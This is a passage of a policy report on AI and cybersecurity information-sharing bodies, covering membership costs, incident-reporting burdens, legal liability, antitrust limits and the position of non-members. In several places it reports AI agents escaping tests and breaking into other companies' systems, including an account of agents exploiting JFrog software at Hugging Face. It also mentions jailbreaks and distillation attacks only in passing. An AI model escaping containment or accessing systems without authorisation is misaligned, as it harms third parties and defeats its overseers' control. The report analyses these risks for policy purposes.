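Reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle takes staff time but is free. Membership bodies usually charge dues. Their members also spend money and time reading alerts, meeting security conditions, keeping evidence and writing reports, and they accept limits on how they use what they learn.

### Dues

Published fee schedules use different measures of member size. Health-ISAC, the centre for healthcare, charges by revenue, from $2,400 a year for members below $100 million to $95,000 for those at $100 billion or more, and gives every member the same benefits. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves American state and local governments, charges by operating budget. The Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* lists a fee of up to $1,495 for budgets under $25 million and a fee of $29,995 for those over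 $1 billion.

The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, lets applicants choose among three membership levels. Its *Membership Agreement* prices them at $3,000, $8,000 and $25,000. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that supports open-source projects for AI agents, charges its ordinary corporate members by headcount. Its fees are a rough guide to what SAFE might charge because the Linux Foundation also hosts the SAFE draft, though the Agentic AI Foundation does not exist to share warnings.

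The table applies these schedules to two invented organisations, one with 30 staff and $10 million a year, the other with 3,000 staff and $2 billion. It includes the first two bodies to show how fees scale, although an AI developer could not normally join them.

| Body | 30 staff | Per employee | 3,000 staff | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-ISAC | $2,400 | $80 | $15,000 | $5 |
| MS-ISAC | $1,495 | $50 | $29,995 | $10 |
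| IT-ISAC (lowest and highest levels) | $3,000 | $100 | $25,000 | $8 |
| Agentic AI Foundation (newcomers) | $10,000 | $333 | $55,000 | $18 |

In every row the larger organisation pays more in total but much less per employee. At some bodies it also gets more benefits. An IT-ISAC brochure lists two guaranteed board seats and unlimited special interest groups for top-level members, and one group for the lowest level. FS-ISAC, the centre for financial services, lists benefits for seven tiers without prices. The lowest tier gets four logins to the main sharing tool, and the highest gets unlimited logins. The lowest three tiers pay extra for automated feeds, which deliver threat data straight to a firm's security software. Firms in these tiers have the fewest analysts, and the feeds would save them the most reading.

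Membership can be expensive even without dues, because members may have to contribute staff time. The AI Alliance, a separate group from the one behind SAFE, charges nothing for community membership but expects members to contribute resources such as staff time to at least one working group. An engineer who spent half a day a week on this would work about 200 hours a year, which at $100 an hour would cost $20,000, more than twice the dues for the IT-ISAC's middle membership level.

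The fees that members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) pay are not public. The FMF's *Our mission* states only that fees from member firms fund it. Its *Form 990*, the tax filing for 2023, shows that it was owed $500,000 at the end of the year, which might be dues from one or more members, or something else. The Linux Foundation mentioned no dues when it announced the SAFE draft.

### A free centre that began to charge

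Membership of MS-ISAC was free until 2025. CISA cut about half of the centre's budget, $10 million, that March, and the remaining federal money ended in September, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). Before the cuts, its budget worked out to roughly $1,100 a year for each of its 18,574 members.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that it had 5,618 members by June 2026, but fewer had chosen to pay. States had bought memberships for 2,895 of them, and the other 2,700 or so, 15% of the original membership, had joined separately. Some of the smallest were paying a reduced fee or nothing.

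The fee was probably not the only obstacle. The Center for Internet Security said state-wide memberships covered close to 28,000 eligible organisations. If that was still true in June, only about one in ten of those that could join at their state's expense had done so. Some may not have known about the offer, and others may have had nobody to read the alerts. Kentucky left after deciding that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result.

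The episode is unusually good evidence of how fees affect small organisations, because the same service went from free to paid within months. But AI start-ups and school districts have different budgets, so $1,495 might not deter a start-up.

The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ* promises non-members, including those who left, finished analysis about two weeks after members get it, and security advisories typically within 72 hours. Dues therefore buy earlier warning as well as extra services. A three-day delay matters little if attackers take a month to exploit a flaw, but the warning may come too late to help if they start within hours, as they did with Magento.

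### Entry conditions and limits on use

An IT-ISAC applicant must submit its articles of incorporation and annual report, if it has them, and give examples of its commitment to security. A company with a foreign parent must also state whether it is publicly traded. The agreement has 33 clauses, which a small firm might pay a lawyer to read. This work probably takes a few days and is needed only once.

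Continuing security conditions can cost much more. The physical security keys that OpenAI requires for Daybreak are cheap, but the cost of Anthropic's conditions for Glasswing partners can't be estimated without seeing them. A round-the-clock contact costs more than security keys, because covering all 168 hours in a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each. That is about one in seven employees at a 30-person company and one in 700 at a 3,000-person company. Most small firms would keep someone on call instead, which is cheaper but unreliable. During Heartbleed, for example, Ubuntu and Gentoo missed their advance notice because one person at Red Hat was asleep.

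Membership can also reduce this expense. MS-ISAC's fee includes round-the-clock monitoring by analysts, and its parent organisation sells protection for individual computers at $54 to $72 each per year. A town hall with 30 computers would pay about $1,600 to $2,200 a year for this protection.

The burden of limits on use is harder to estimate. IT-ISAC members must protect confidential information for two years. They may pass it to customers and suppliers only under a confidentiality agreement at least as strict as their own, and may not repackage substantially all of it as a new commercial service. A developer with 200 business customers might need 200 signed agreements before it could warn them all. At half an hour each, that is 100 hours of work, and the warning could be out of date before the last customer signed. A firm whose standard contract already contained suitable terms would avoid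 most of this work and delay.

The FMF's rule that members use shared findings only for safety and security would be especially hard to follow for a 30-person company with no separate safety team, because the engineer who reads a competitor's warning may also work on improving the company's own model.

### Official estimates of reporting costs

The best-known American cost estimate comes from CISA's 2024 proposal to require critical-infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA estimated that the rule would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years. It assumed the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would file about 210,000 reports in that time.

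These figures imply about $4,400 per organisation, or $400 a year, though costs would vary widely because most organisations would report once or never. CISA expected industry to spend the most on becoming familiar with the rule, followed by preserving data and records, and then the reports themselves. The total cost divided by the number of reports, about $6,700, therefore overstates the cost of each report. Reading a rule takes a small company about as long as a large one. The proposal partly addresses this by exempting most small businesses unless they meet sector-specific criteria. CISA was still seeking comments on the rule in June 2026, according to the National Association of Counties' *CISA Schedules Virtual Town Hall for Counties to Comment on Key Cybersecurity* (2026).

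The European Commission estimated in 2022 that the Cyber Resilience Act would cost companies about €29 billion in total. That figure includes secure design, testing and documentation as well as reporting, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a single report. It also doesn't cover incidents in which an AI agent breaks out of a test.

### The cost of one incident

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and enters accounts at three other companies, exposing no customer data. Its developer belongs to an exchange with SAFE's proposed duties. The hours below are invented, since nobody has yet reported an incident to SAFE, and they rest on these assumptions:

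- Staff time costs $100 an hour at both developers.
- Both already keep adequate logs.
- The small developer has no lawyer and buys 15 hours of outside advice at $500 an hour. The large one uses its own lawyers, whose time is in the table.
- The costs exclude investigating and repairing the fault, which both would do anyway, and any lost sales or lawsuits.

| Step | 30-person developer | 3,000-person developer |
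|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the event is reportable | 2 people × 3 hours = 6 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Collect and preserve evidence | 1 × 40 = 40 | 3 × 20 = 60 |
| Identify and notify the affected companies | 2 × 8 = 16 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| Write the first confidential report | 2 × 6 = 12 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Advise other customers | 1 × 8 = 8 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| Write the public account | 3 × 8 = 24 | 6 × 10 = 60 |
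| Report on repairs | 1 × 8 = 8 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| **Total hours** | **114** | **260** |
| **Cost, including outside lawyer** | **$18,900** | **$26,000** |
| **Cost per employee** | **$630** | **$9** |

The large developer has 100 times as many staff but spends only 2.3 times as many hours. Deciding whether to report and writing the reports take roughly the same time whatever a member's size, because the exchange asks every member the same questions. The large developer's extra hours come from having more systems to search, more customers to advise and more managers who want to approve the text.

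Time may be a bigger problem than money. The first four steps must be finished in the four business days before the confidential report is due. They take the small developer 74 hours, enough to occupy more than two people full-time. Those people are probably also the ones who understand the agent and need to stop it. The large developer needs about four people out of 3,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about logs. If the small developer first had to spend 200 hours building a system to record its agents' actions, that would cost $20,000, more than the incident itself. Handling a near miss would take 18 hours if it required only the decision and a confidential report, so ten in a year would cost $18,000.

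A large developer will also have more incidents, since it runs more agents. It would need about 73 times as many as the small developer for its reporting cost per employee to be the same. A company that runs agents on a huge scale could have that many, and the duty would then no longer fall harder on the small firm. Reports should also get cheaper as staff reuse templates, which favours the company with more practice.

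### Whether the alerts are worth reading

IT-ISAC's *Return on Investment* claims that members get access to benefits worth over $100,000 a year on average. The figure includes contact with other members' analysts and daily reports that save analysts' time. This is a sales document. The benefits are worth that much only to a company that would otherwise have paid that much for them.

A rough break-even calculation is more useful. Suppose the 30-person developer joins the IT-ISAC at its lowest level and receives four alerts each working day, or about 1,000 a year. At six minutes each, reading them takes 100 hours and costs $10,000 in staff time. The $3,000 membership fee brings the total to $13,000. If 1% of the alerts, or ten, lead to useful action, they must save an average of $1,300 each for the developer to break even. If only one does, it must save $13,000. An alert that prevented a break-in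 could easily save that much, but the developer can't know in advance whether one will come.

Removing half the irrelevant alerts would save this developer almost $5,000, which is more than the whole fee. The 3,000-person developer could read the same alerts in the same 100 hours, and each useful alert would help it protect far more servers.

People who run these centres also worry about noise. At a March conference panel covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality centre asked how to use AI to send warnings faster "without diluting the message". She feared that members would lose trust in their centres if automation lowered the quality of the warnings. John Denning of FS-ISAC said his centre focused on advice members could act on.

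An organisation that joins several bodies has more to read. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that the government's proposed AI-ISAC would duplicate the work of existing centres. The IT-ISAC is hardly neutral, because it would have to compete with the new centre for members. Even so, a small developer might prefer one source of warnings to three, if that source covered misbehaving agents as well as ordinary attacks.

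Members can also get practical help from one another. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran were flooding large American banks with traffic and hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared a name with a large one. Denise Anderson, who runs Health-ISAC, told the same panel that FS-ISAC members sent staff to help the small bank restart. The bank could not have kept those people on its own payroll for such an unlikely event.

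### Strict conditions and the size of members

Strict conditions that identify reliable members can lower the risk of a leak or let a group admit more members at the same risk. In the leak model, a group of 50 had a 22% chance of a leak. If checks on applicants halved each member's chance of leaking, the group's chance would fall to about 12%. Alternatively, the group could grow to 100 members and keep the risk at 22%.

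Demanding membership conditions may also encourage care, since a company that worked hard to qualify has more to lose from expulsion. The threat of damages adds little to this incentive at the IT-ISAC, whose agreement caps liability for a breach of confidentiality at twice the member's annual dues, which is $6,000 at the lowest membership level.

The counterargument is that dues, staffing requirements and paperwork mostly measure an applicant's size. A 30-person developer could meet none of these requirements and still keep secrets well, while Microsoft's entry conditions did not stop Hangzhou DPTech from breaking its non-disclosure agreement. There are too few such cases to compare leaks by company size, and small firms have had fewer chances to leak because they have received fewer secrets.

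Large members also have more people who can leak. If each person with access had a 0.1% chance of leaking a given secret, a company with four readers would have a 0.4% chance of a leak, and a company with 20 would have about a 2% chance. The small company would be the greater risk only if each of its readers were more than about five times as likely to leak. That could happen if it had no security staff and its employees read warnings on unprotected laptops, so some security conditions are justified for members of any size.

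The FMF's capability condition is a poor test of reliability. The Forum now counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This is easier to meet than the founders' 2023 definition, but training such a model still takes far more money than most 30-person companies have. A company that meets the condition could probably use a finding about frontier models, but this is almost no evidence of whether it would keep the finding secret. The linux-distros list, which charges no dues, tests reliability more directly by looking at an applicant's record.

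## Liability, antitrust and confidentiality

The last section's cost estimates left out lawsuits, which may worry a company far more than paperwork. If filing a candid report raised a developer's chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $200,000, more than ten times the $18,900 the small developer would spend on handling the incident. These figures are invented, but a company's lawyers could reasonably do a similar calculation and advise it to say nothing.

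### Why lawyers may advise silence

Suppose an engineer writes to an exchange that her company's AI agents escaped from a test in May and that nobody added monitoring afterwards. Plaintiffs, regulators and competitors might all want to read her message.

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and marking a document confidential does not usually exempt it. Courts also generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. If the company improves its monitoring after an incident, the federal rules of evidence bar a plaintiff from using the improvement to prove negligence, but many courts still admit the company's analysis of what went wrong.

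Companies often have outside lawyers commission an investigation, hoping to keep the findings privileged so that opponents in a lawsuit can't demand them. This can fail if the report circulates widely. After a 2019 breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to give customers' lawyers a report by the security firm Mandiant. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. An incident report written for an exchange of more than a hundred companies would be even harder to present as legal advice.

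A regulator could treat the engineer's sentence as an admission, and a competitor could repeat it to customers. SAFE's draft has no safe harbour, so its members would depend on existing legal protections. In the United States, most of these come from the 2015 sharing law.

### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The law lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the government. The U.S. Code (2024) defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as hostile scanning of a network, a security vulnerability, "a method of defeating a security control", or the harm an incident caused. PolicyRisk summarises a defensive measure as a tool or action that detects, stops or reduces a threat. A patch or a detection rule would normally qualify.

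Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company that shares information must do so for a cybersecurity purpose, protect the information from intruders, and remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat. The removal requirement matters for AI incidents because investigators may need users' prompts, which often contain personal details.

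| Risk | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sues over the act of sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss the case | Lawsuits over the failure itself |
| A regulator uses the information | No government may use it to regulate lawful activities | Unlawful conduct; the information may also inform new security rules |
| A journalist or competitor files a public-records request | Agencies must withhold the information | The company's own copy, which a plaintiff may still demand |
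| The company loses legal privilege or trade-secret protection | Giving information to the federal government does not waive either | Information given to other companies |
| Sharing breaks antitrust law | An exemption covers exchanges made for cybersecurity | Exchanges about prices, customers or business plans |

The protection in the first row covers only sharing information. If an agent broke into the hypothetical hospital, the hospital could not sue the agent's developer for telling other companies about the method, but it could still sue over the break-in. The law therefore removes only a small part of the legal risk that concerned the lawyers, and the engineer's sentence about monitoring still creates such a risk.

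To be immune from lawsuits over an electronic report, a company must generally submit it through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The U.S. Code makes exceptions for follow-up messages and for companies talking to their own regulators. A company reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle, which the Treasury leads, would want confirmation that the clearinghouse's web form counts as part of that process.

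The law lets officials use the information only for cybersecurity, to identify threats and vulnerabilities, and to deal with serious dangers and certain crimes, including espionage. The permitted uses don't include the government's own spying. But the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities" unaffected, so the restriction may not stop a spy agency from exploiting a reported flaw.

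Recipients must obey any lawful restriction that the sender puts on an indicator. This may give some legal force to a Traffic Light Protocol label, which has none by itself.

### Whether the law covers AI findings

The definitions date from 2015, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) points out that they do not specifically address AI. They concern threats to information systems and the data in them, but many AI findings concern threats to other things.

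| Finding | Is it covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that makes a model reveal other customers' data | Probably | It threatens the confidentiality of data |
| A jailbreak that gets a model to write attack code | Arguably | The safeguard protects other people's systems, not the model's own |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon | Probably not | No information system is at risk |
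| A finding that a model can exploit particular software flaws | Yes for the flaws, doubtful for the model's general ability | A flaw is an indicator, but a test score may not be |
| A finding that a model could help to make a biological weapon | Probably not | No information system is at risk |
| An account of how an agent broke into another company | Yes for the method and the harm, doubtful for the causes | Management failures are not needed to describe the threat |

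These are readings of the text, not court rulings. The second row depends on whether a model's refusal training counts as a "security control". A company would argue that it does, because the training keeps attackers from using the model against other systems. An opponent would reply that when a model writes attack code on request, it is working normally and nobody has breached it.

The last row applies to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents caused harm that nobody had authorised, and the definition of a threat does not seem to require a malicious person. OpenAI would therefore probably have been well protected if it had described how the agents exploited JFrog's software. Its account of the warning signs that staff missed in May is less clearly an indicator, although other developers could learn more from it than from the details of the exploit.

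By the same test, the law covers only part of the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF's) agreement. It probably covers most vulnerabilities and threats of unauthorised access, but probably not findings about biological weapons. Sharing those findings is still legal, since the law does not restrict otherwise lawful disclosures, but members have no special immunity for doing so and must rely on their contracts and ordinary law.

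Distillation is a harder case because the definition of a threat excludes conduct that merely breaks a consumer product's terms of service. That exclusion might cover someone who copied a model's abilities through an ordinary consumer account, but it would not cover someone who used stolen credentials. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said the law would still benefit from an update covering matters such as distillation attacks.

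### A law that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the law to last ten years. Since then it has survived on short extensions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restores it until 30 January 2026 |
| End of January 2026 | It lapses again |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress restores it until 30 September 2026, with effect back to the first expiry |
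| 2 September 2026 | Congress extends it until 11 December 2026 |
| 8 December 2026 | House leaders introduce a spending bill that would extend it again |

After the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 first expired, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that losing its protections could discourage sharing. Congress extended the act through January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*), but it then lapsed again, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The February extension was retroactive (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026), so a company that shared information in October 2025 was eventually protected, but it could not have known this when it decided to share.

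The September extension was part of a stopgap spending law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The December bill, another stopgap, would fund the government until 19 March 2027. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending* that the cyber information-sharing law would expire at the end of that week unless Congress acted.

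A longer renewal has support from both parties. In November, 35 business groups asked for ten years, arguing that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill included such an extension but the Senate version did not. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and wants the renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so he will lose the chair.

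If the law expires, it continues to protect sharing that took place while it was in force, so the expiry affects only new exchanges.

The effect on new exchanges seems to have been modest so far. The Congressional Research Service warned that private exchange of threat information might collapse without the law. Daniel, who has watched such exchanges through two lapses, had not seen "too much change", but he thought uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Established groups can rely on existing contracts and habits. The schemes for AI companies are mostly new or still proposals, so uncertainty would hurt them most.

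### The White House's December instruction

On 7 December the White House told regulators to immediately review their policies on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and then to take whatever lawful steps they can to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The president's AI task force had discussed the same problem on 12 November, but the meeting produced no new legal protection (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears*).

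President Donald Trump's memo covers incidents that companies have no duty to disclose. Agencies have 12 months to encourage companies to share them and are expected to propose ways to reduce the liability that a report can bring, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, citing Bloomberg. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they reported.

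The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the law. The memo could replace only part of the law. A federal regulator can promise not to punish a company that comes forward, but it can't stop customers or a state attorney general from suing. A memo also can't create an antitrust exemption. So far it only instructs officials to look for protections, so it does not yet protect companies that report incidents.

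### What competitors may tell each other

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can break this law by exchanging information that helps them coordinate prices or output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, as well as help with preventing or investigating a cybersecurity threat. It does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

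Two kinds of AI warning come close to antitrust limits. A member that reports an alarming ability in an unreleased model may also reveal what it plans to sell next. A list of accounts suspected of distillation is partly a list of customers, and if three members agreed to refuse service to everyone on it, a person wrongly included could call this a boycott. Members would be safer sharing the pattern of queries and each deciding whom to block.

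Ordinary antitrust law also leaves considerable room for sharing, even without the exemption. In a joint policy statement in April 2014, more than a year before Congress passed the law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed cybersecurity sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Threat information is usually technical, and a rival can learn little about prices or business plans from the pattern of an attack. The agencies would consider an exchange's purpose, the kind of information involved and the likely effect on competition.

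The statement does not depend on the 2015 sharing law, so it would remain useful if that law expired. However, it describes how two agencies intend to enforce antitrust law and does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Meserole's request to Congress for clearer guidance therefore makes most sense for information about distillation and dangerous capabilities, which is more commercial than an attack pattern.

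### How a closed group could face a challenge

An excluded competitor could also complain that a sharing group shares too little. In the closest precedent, the Supreme Court held in 1945 that the Associated Press had violated antitrust law by letting members obstruct membership applications from their own competitors and by forbidding members to pass its news to outsiders.

A developer outside the FMF might argue that FMF members control information it needs to compete, but it would have a difficult case. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat every exclusion from a cooperative as automatically illegal. A plaintiff who wants an exclusion treated that way must generally show that the group has market power or controls something essential to competition. Otherwise the court weighs the harm to competition against the group's reasons for the exclusion.

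The FMF could defend its small size and its safety record requirement by citing the risk of leaks. Its capability requirement would be harder to defend, because a company's capability is a poor guide to whether it keeps secrets. A court would also ask whether members gained a commercial advantage from the warnings. The group would strengthen its position by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for each rejection and allowing appeals.

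The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does little for either members or non-members of a sharing group. It does not permit boycotts, but an organisation that receives information under it gains no right to receive more. It also creates no duty to warn others or to act on a warning, so a non-member that suffered an attack could not use it to sue a member that had known about the flaw and kept quiet.

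### The slowdown lawsuit

In a separate antitrust dispute, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

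The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and several executives can publicly support the same policy without making one. But delaying releases is a legally riskier subject for competitors to discuss than security threats. Competitors that agree to release products later are restricting output, which harms customers in much the same way as raising prices. Sharing a jailbreak helps them all make their products safer without limiting when they can sell them.

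Information sharing and agreements about output could overlap. Suppose one member of the Frontier Model Forum reports a dangerous capability and the others test their own models for it. If each member then decides for itself whether to postpone a release, they are still only sharing information. But if they agree that nobody will release a model before March, they have made an agreement about output, which the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would probably not protect.

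In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Their position is persuasive for threat sharing, because existing law already allows most of it and a broad exemption could also protect a cartel that claimed to be acting for safety. The case for a waiver is stronger if companies need to agree on a pause, because guidance can't make an illegal agreement legal.

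### Private meetings with the government

The public-records exemption protects the indicators that companies send to officials. Meetings between executives and officials to discuss threats and policy raise a different problem. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires a group that gives the government collective advice to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. Few companies would describe an unfixed vulnerability under those conditions.

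In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and used a power in the Homeland Security Act to exempt it from these rules. Industry councils could then meet officials privately under CIPAC. Those meetings lost the exemption when the department ended CIPAC in March 2025. Companies can speak as freely in its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, only if it has an equivalent exemption.

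The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects only some of what companies share with officials. Officials must withhold cyber threat indicators from the public, and rules against private contact with decision-makers do not apply when a company provides them. A general discussion of which sectors are weakest, or of how to regulate AI agents, may contain no indicators, so these protections may not cover it.

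### European law

The European Union's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2 (2022), requires member states to let organisations voluntarily exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and near misses. The American definition does not mention near misses. Under NIS2, notifying the authorities of an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability, but an injured customer can still sue, as in the United States.

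European companies have no equivalent of the American antitrust exemption. Companies that share information must comply with the ordinary ban on agreements that restrict competition, and each must judge whether its own exchange is lawful. They must also have a legal basis for sharing any personal data. However, NIS2 has no expiry date, so European companies do not have to check whether their protection is about to lapse.

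## Effects on smaller developers and non-members

Most of the laws in the last section protect organisations that share information, but few entitle anyone else to receive it. What outsiders learn therefore depends mainly on what members choose to share. The effect also varies among outsiders, because a start-up, a university and a volunteer programmer would not all benefit from the same warning.

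### Who is outside, and what they lack

| Outsider | Usual reason for being outside | What it mainly lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that trains models | Too small, or its models are not capable enough | Warnings about attacks that also work on its models, and staff to act on them |
| Open-weight developer | Often left out of closed discussions | A way to repair copies that people have already downloaded |
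| Academic group | Has no widely used product to protect | Access to restricted models, so it can't check claims about them |
| Independent researcher | Programmes mostly admit organisations | The tools that vendors' own teams now use |
| Open-source maintainer | Not invited, or too busy to apply | People to write and test repairs |
| Firm in an excluded country | A developer's terms or a government order | Permission, however good its security is |

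The hypothetical hospital builds no software or models, so it mainly needs a finished repair.

An invitation to join a disclosure group would not solve every start-up's problem, because a start-up without security staff could join several groups and still leave their alerts unread. CSIAC's *Bridging Cybersecurity Gaps in Small Business Security Operation Centers* (2025), a report from a US defence information centre, links an organisation's size to its access to security tools and threat intelligence.

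Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. American ones are reportedly exempt from the White House's voluntary review of frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption saves them work but may also give them less contact with the officials who examine their competitors' models. Meta and OpenAI have both published weights and belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), so not all open-weight developers are outsiders.

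Academic groups have a particular interest in checking what restricted models can do. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that closing a model completely can make its defensive effect "narrow, non-reproducible, and dependent on a vendor's private allocation decisions".

Open-source maintainers are unusual among non-members because they may still be the first to hear about flaws in their own projects. Johnston (2026) reports in *Project Glasswing*, an article for the firm Liverton Security, that Daniel Stenberg of curl was not part of Project Glasswing and said it had left out many projects the internet depends on. Maintainers of critical projects can apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme. The Linux Foundation, a Glasswing partner, acknowledges that advanced security tools used to be a luxury for organisations with large budgets, while maintainers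 had to manage alone.

Firms in China and Russia can't use any of Anthropic's models. Since September 2025, the ban has also covered companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate. Other countries have limited access. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a few unnamed Indian organisations joined Glasswing. Governments can also cut off existing customers with little notice. In *A Eulogy for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Olang', 2026), a writer in Nairobi describes losing access under the US order of 12 June, which covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

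### The measured gap

The best evidence on what outsiders miss comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms that could not join. It counts the flaws published in each group's products during the six months before and after the April 2026 launch.

Before the launch, a Glasswing firm published about 29 flaws a month. That number then rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about four a month to 32. The increase included the most damaging kind of flaw, which increased about two and a half times.

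The Chinese firms also had AI tools, but weaker ones. On a test of building working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and a leading Chinese model scored 21.4. Chinese firms also differ from American ones in size and in disclosure rules, so Mosk made a second comparison with 26 large American and other non-Chinese firms that were not in Glasswing at its launch. This comparison gave a less certain estimate, an increase of about 40%. It ends in May, before Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Glasswing.

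Finding more flaws has not yet produced a measurable fall in attacks. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms were publishing many flaws that attackers were not using. The number exploited did not change relative to the 26 large firms. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. He adds that any benefit may take time to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of the recent attacks before the launch.

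These figures describe products, not the organisations that run them. Mosk does not observe when users installed repairs or measure whether members suffered fewer break-ins than non-members. A simple comparison of break-in rates would be hard to interpret, because members tend to be larger, which makes them more attractive targets, but also tend to have better defences.

### Hearing later

In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a tool for managing web servers, privately told hosting companies about a serious flaw, and hosting companies took cPanel offline the same day. According to MacDonald's field notes, the flaw's public record and a working attack appeared about 27 hours after the private notice. Someone who ran cPanel on a single server of their own could not take the same precaution in time, because the attack was already public when they could first read about the flaw.

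webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that KnownHost, a hosting company, had seen attempts to exploit the flaw since 23 February. The 27-hour private notice window therefore made up less than 2% of the time between the first known attempts and the public record. Recognising those early attempts would have helped both groups far more than an extra day's notice would have helped the outsiders.

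A capable outsider can also make up for a late start. In *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026), the web host Reclaim Hosting starts its timeline with PHP's public announcement on 20 October, which suggests the company had no advance notice. It put temporary protections in place and patched all its shared and managed hosting within a day of the release. It saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws on its servers. This is one company's account of its own work, and many site owners have nobody who could respond so quickly.

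Outsiders may never hear about flaws in how models behave. A start-up might learn that its model is vulnerable to a jailbreak only when an attacker uses it, even if FMF members have already shared that jailbreak with each other. Outsiders can't measure how often this happens.

Under the earlier formula, an outsider who is notified late can still be better off than with immediate publication. This was probably true of the small cloud providers affected by Meltdown and Spectre.

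### Clues in members' fixes

A member that ships a fix early can expose everyone who does not yet have it, as Chainguard did with PHP2Shell. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, later defended the release by saying that attacks had already been reported. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports did not hold up.

If attackers already knew about the flaw, the early release protected Chainguard's customers and gave attackers little new information, but if they didn't, it showed them where to look. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, which gives Lorenc some support, but a single attempt is a weak reason to expose every other PHP site.

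When a company runs a model on its own servers, attackers can't inspect the repair, but they can notice that a jailbreak has stopped working and try it on a smaller developer's model. Attackers' incentives make this plausible, but the evidence from Glasswing does not test it.

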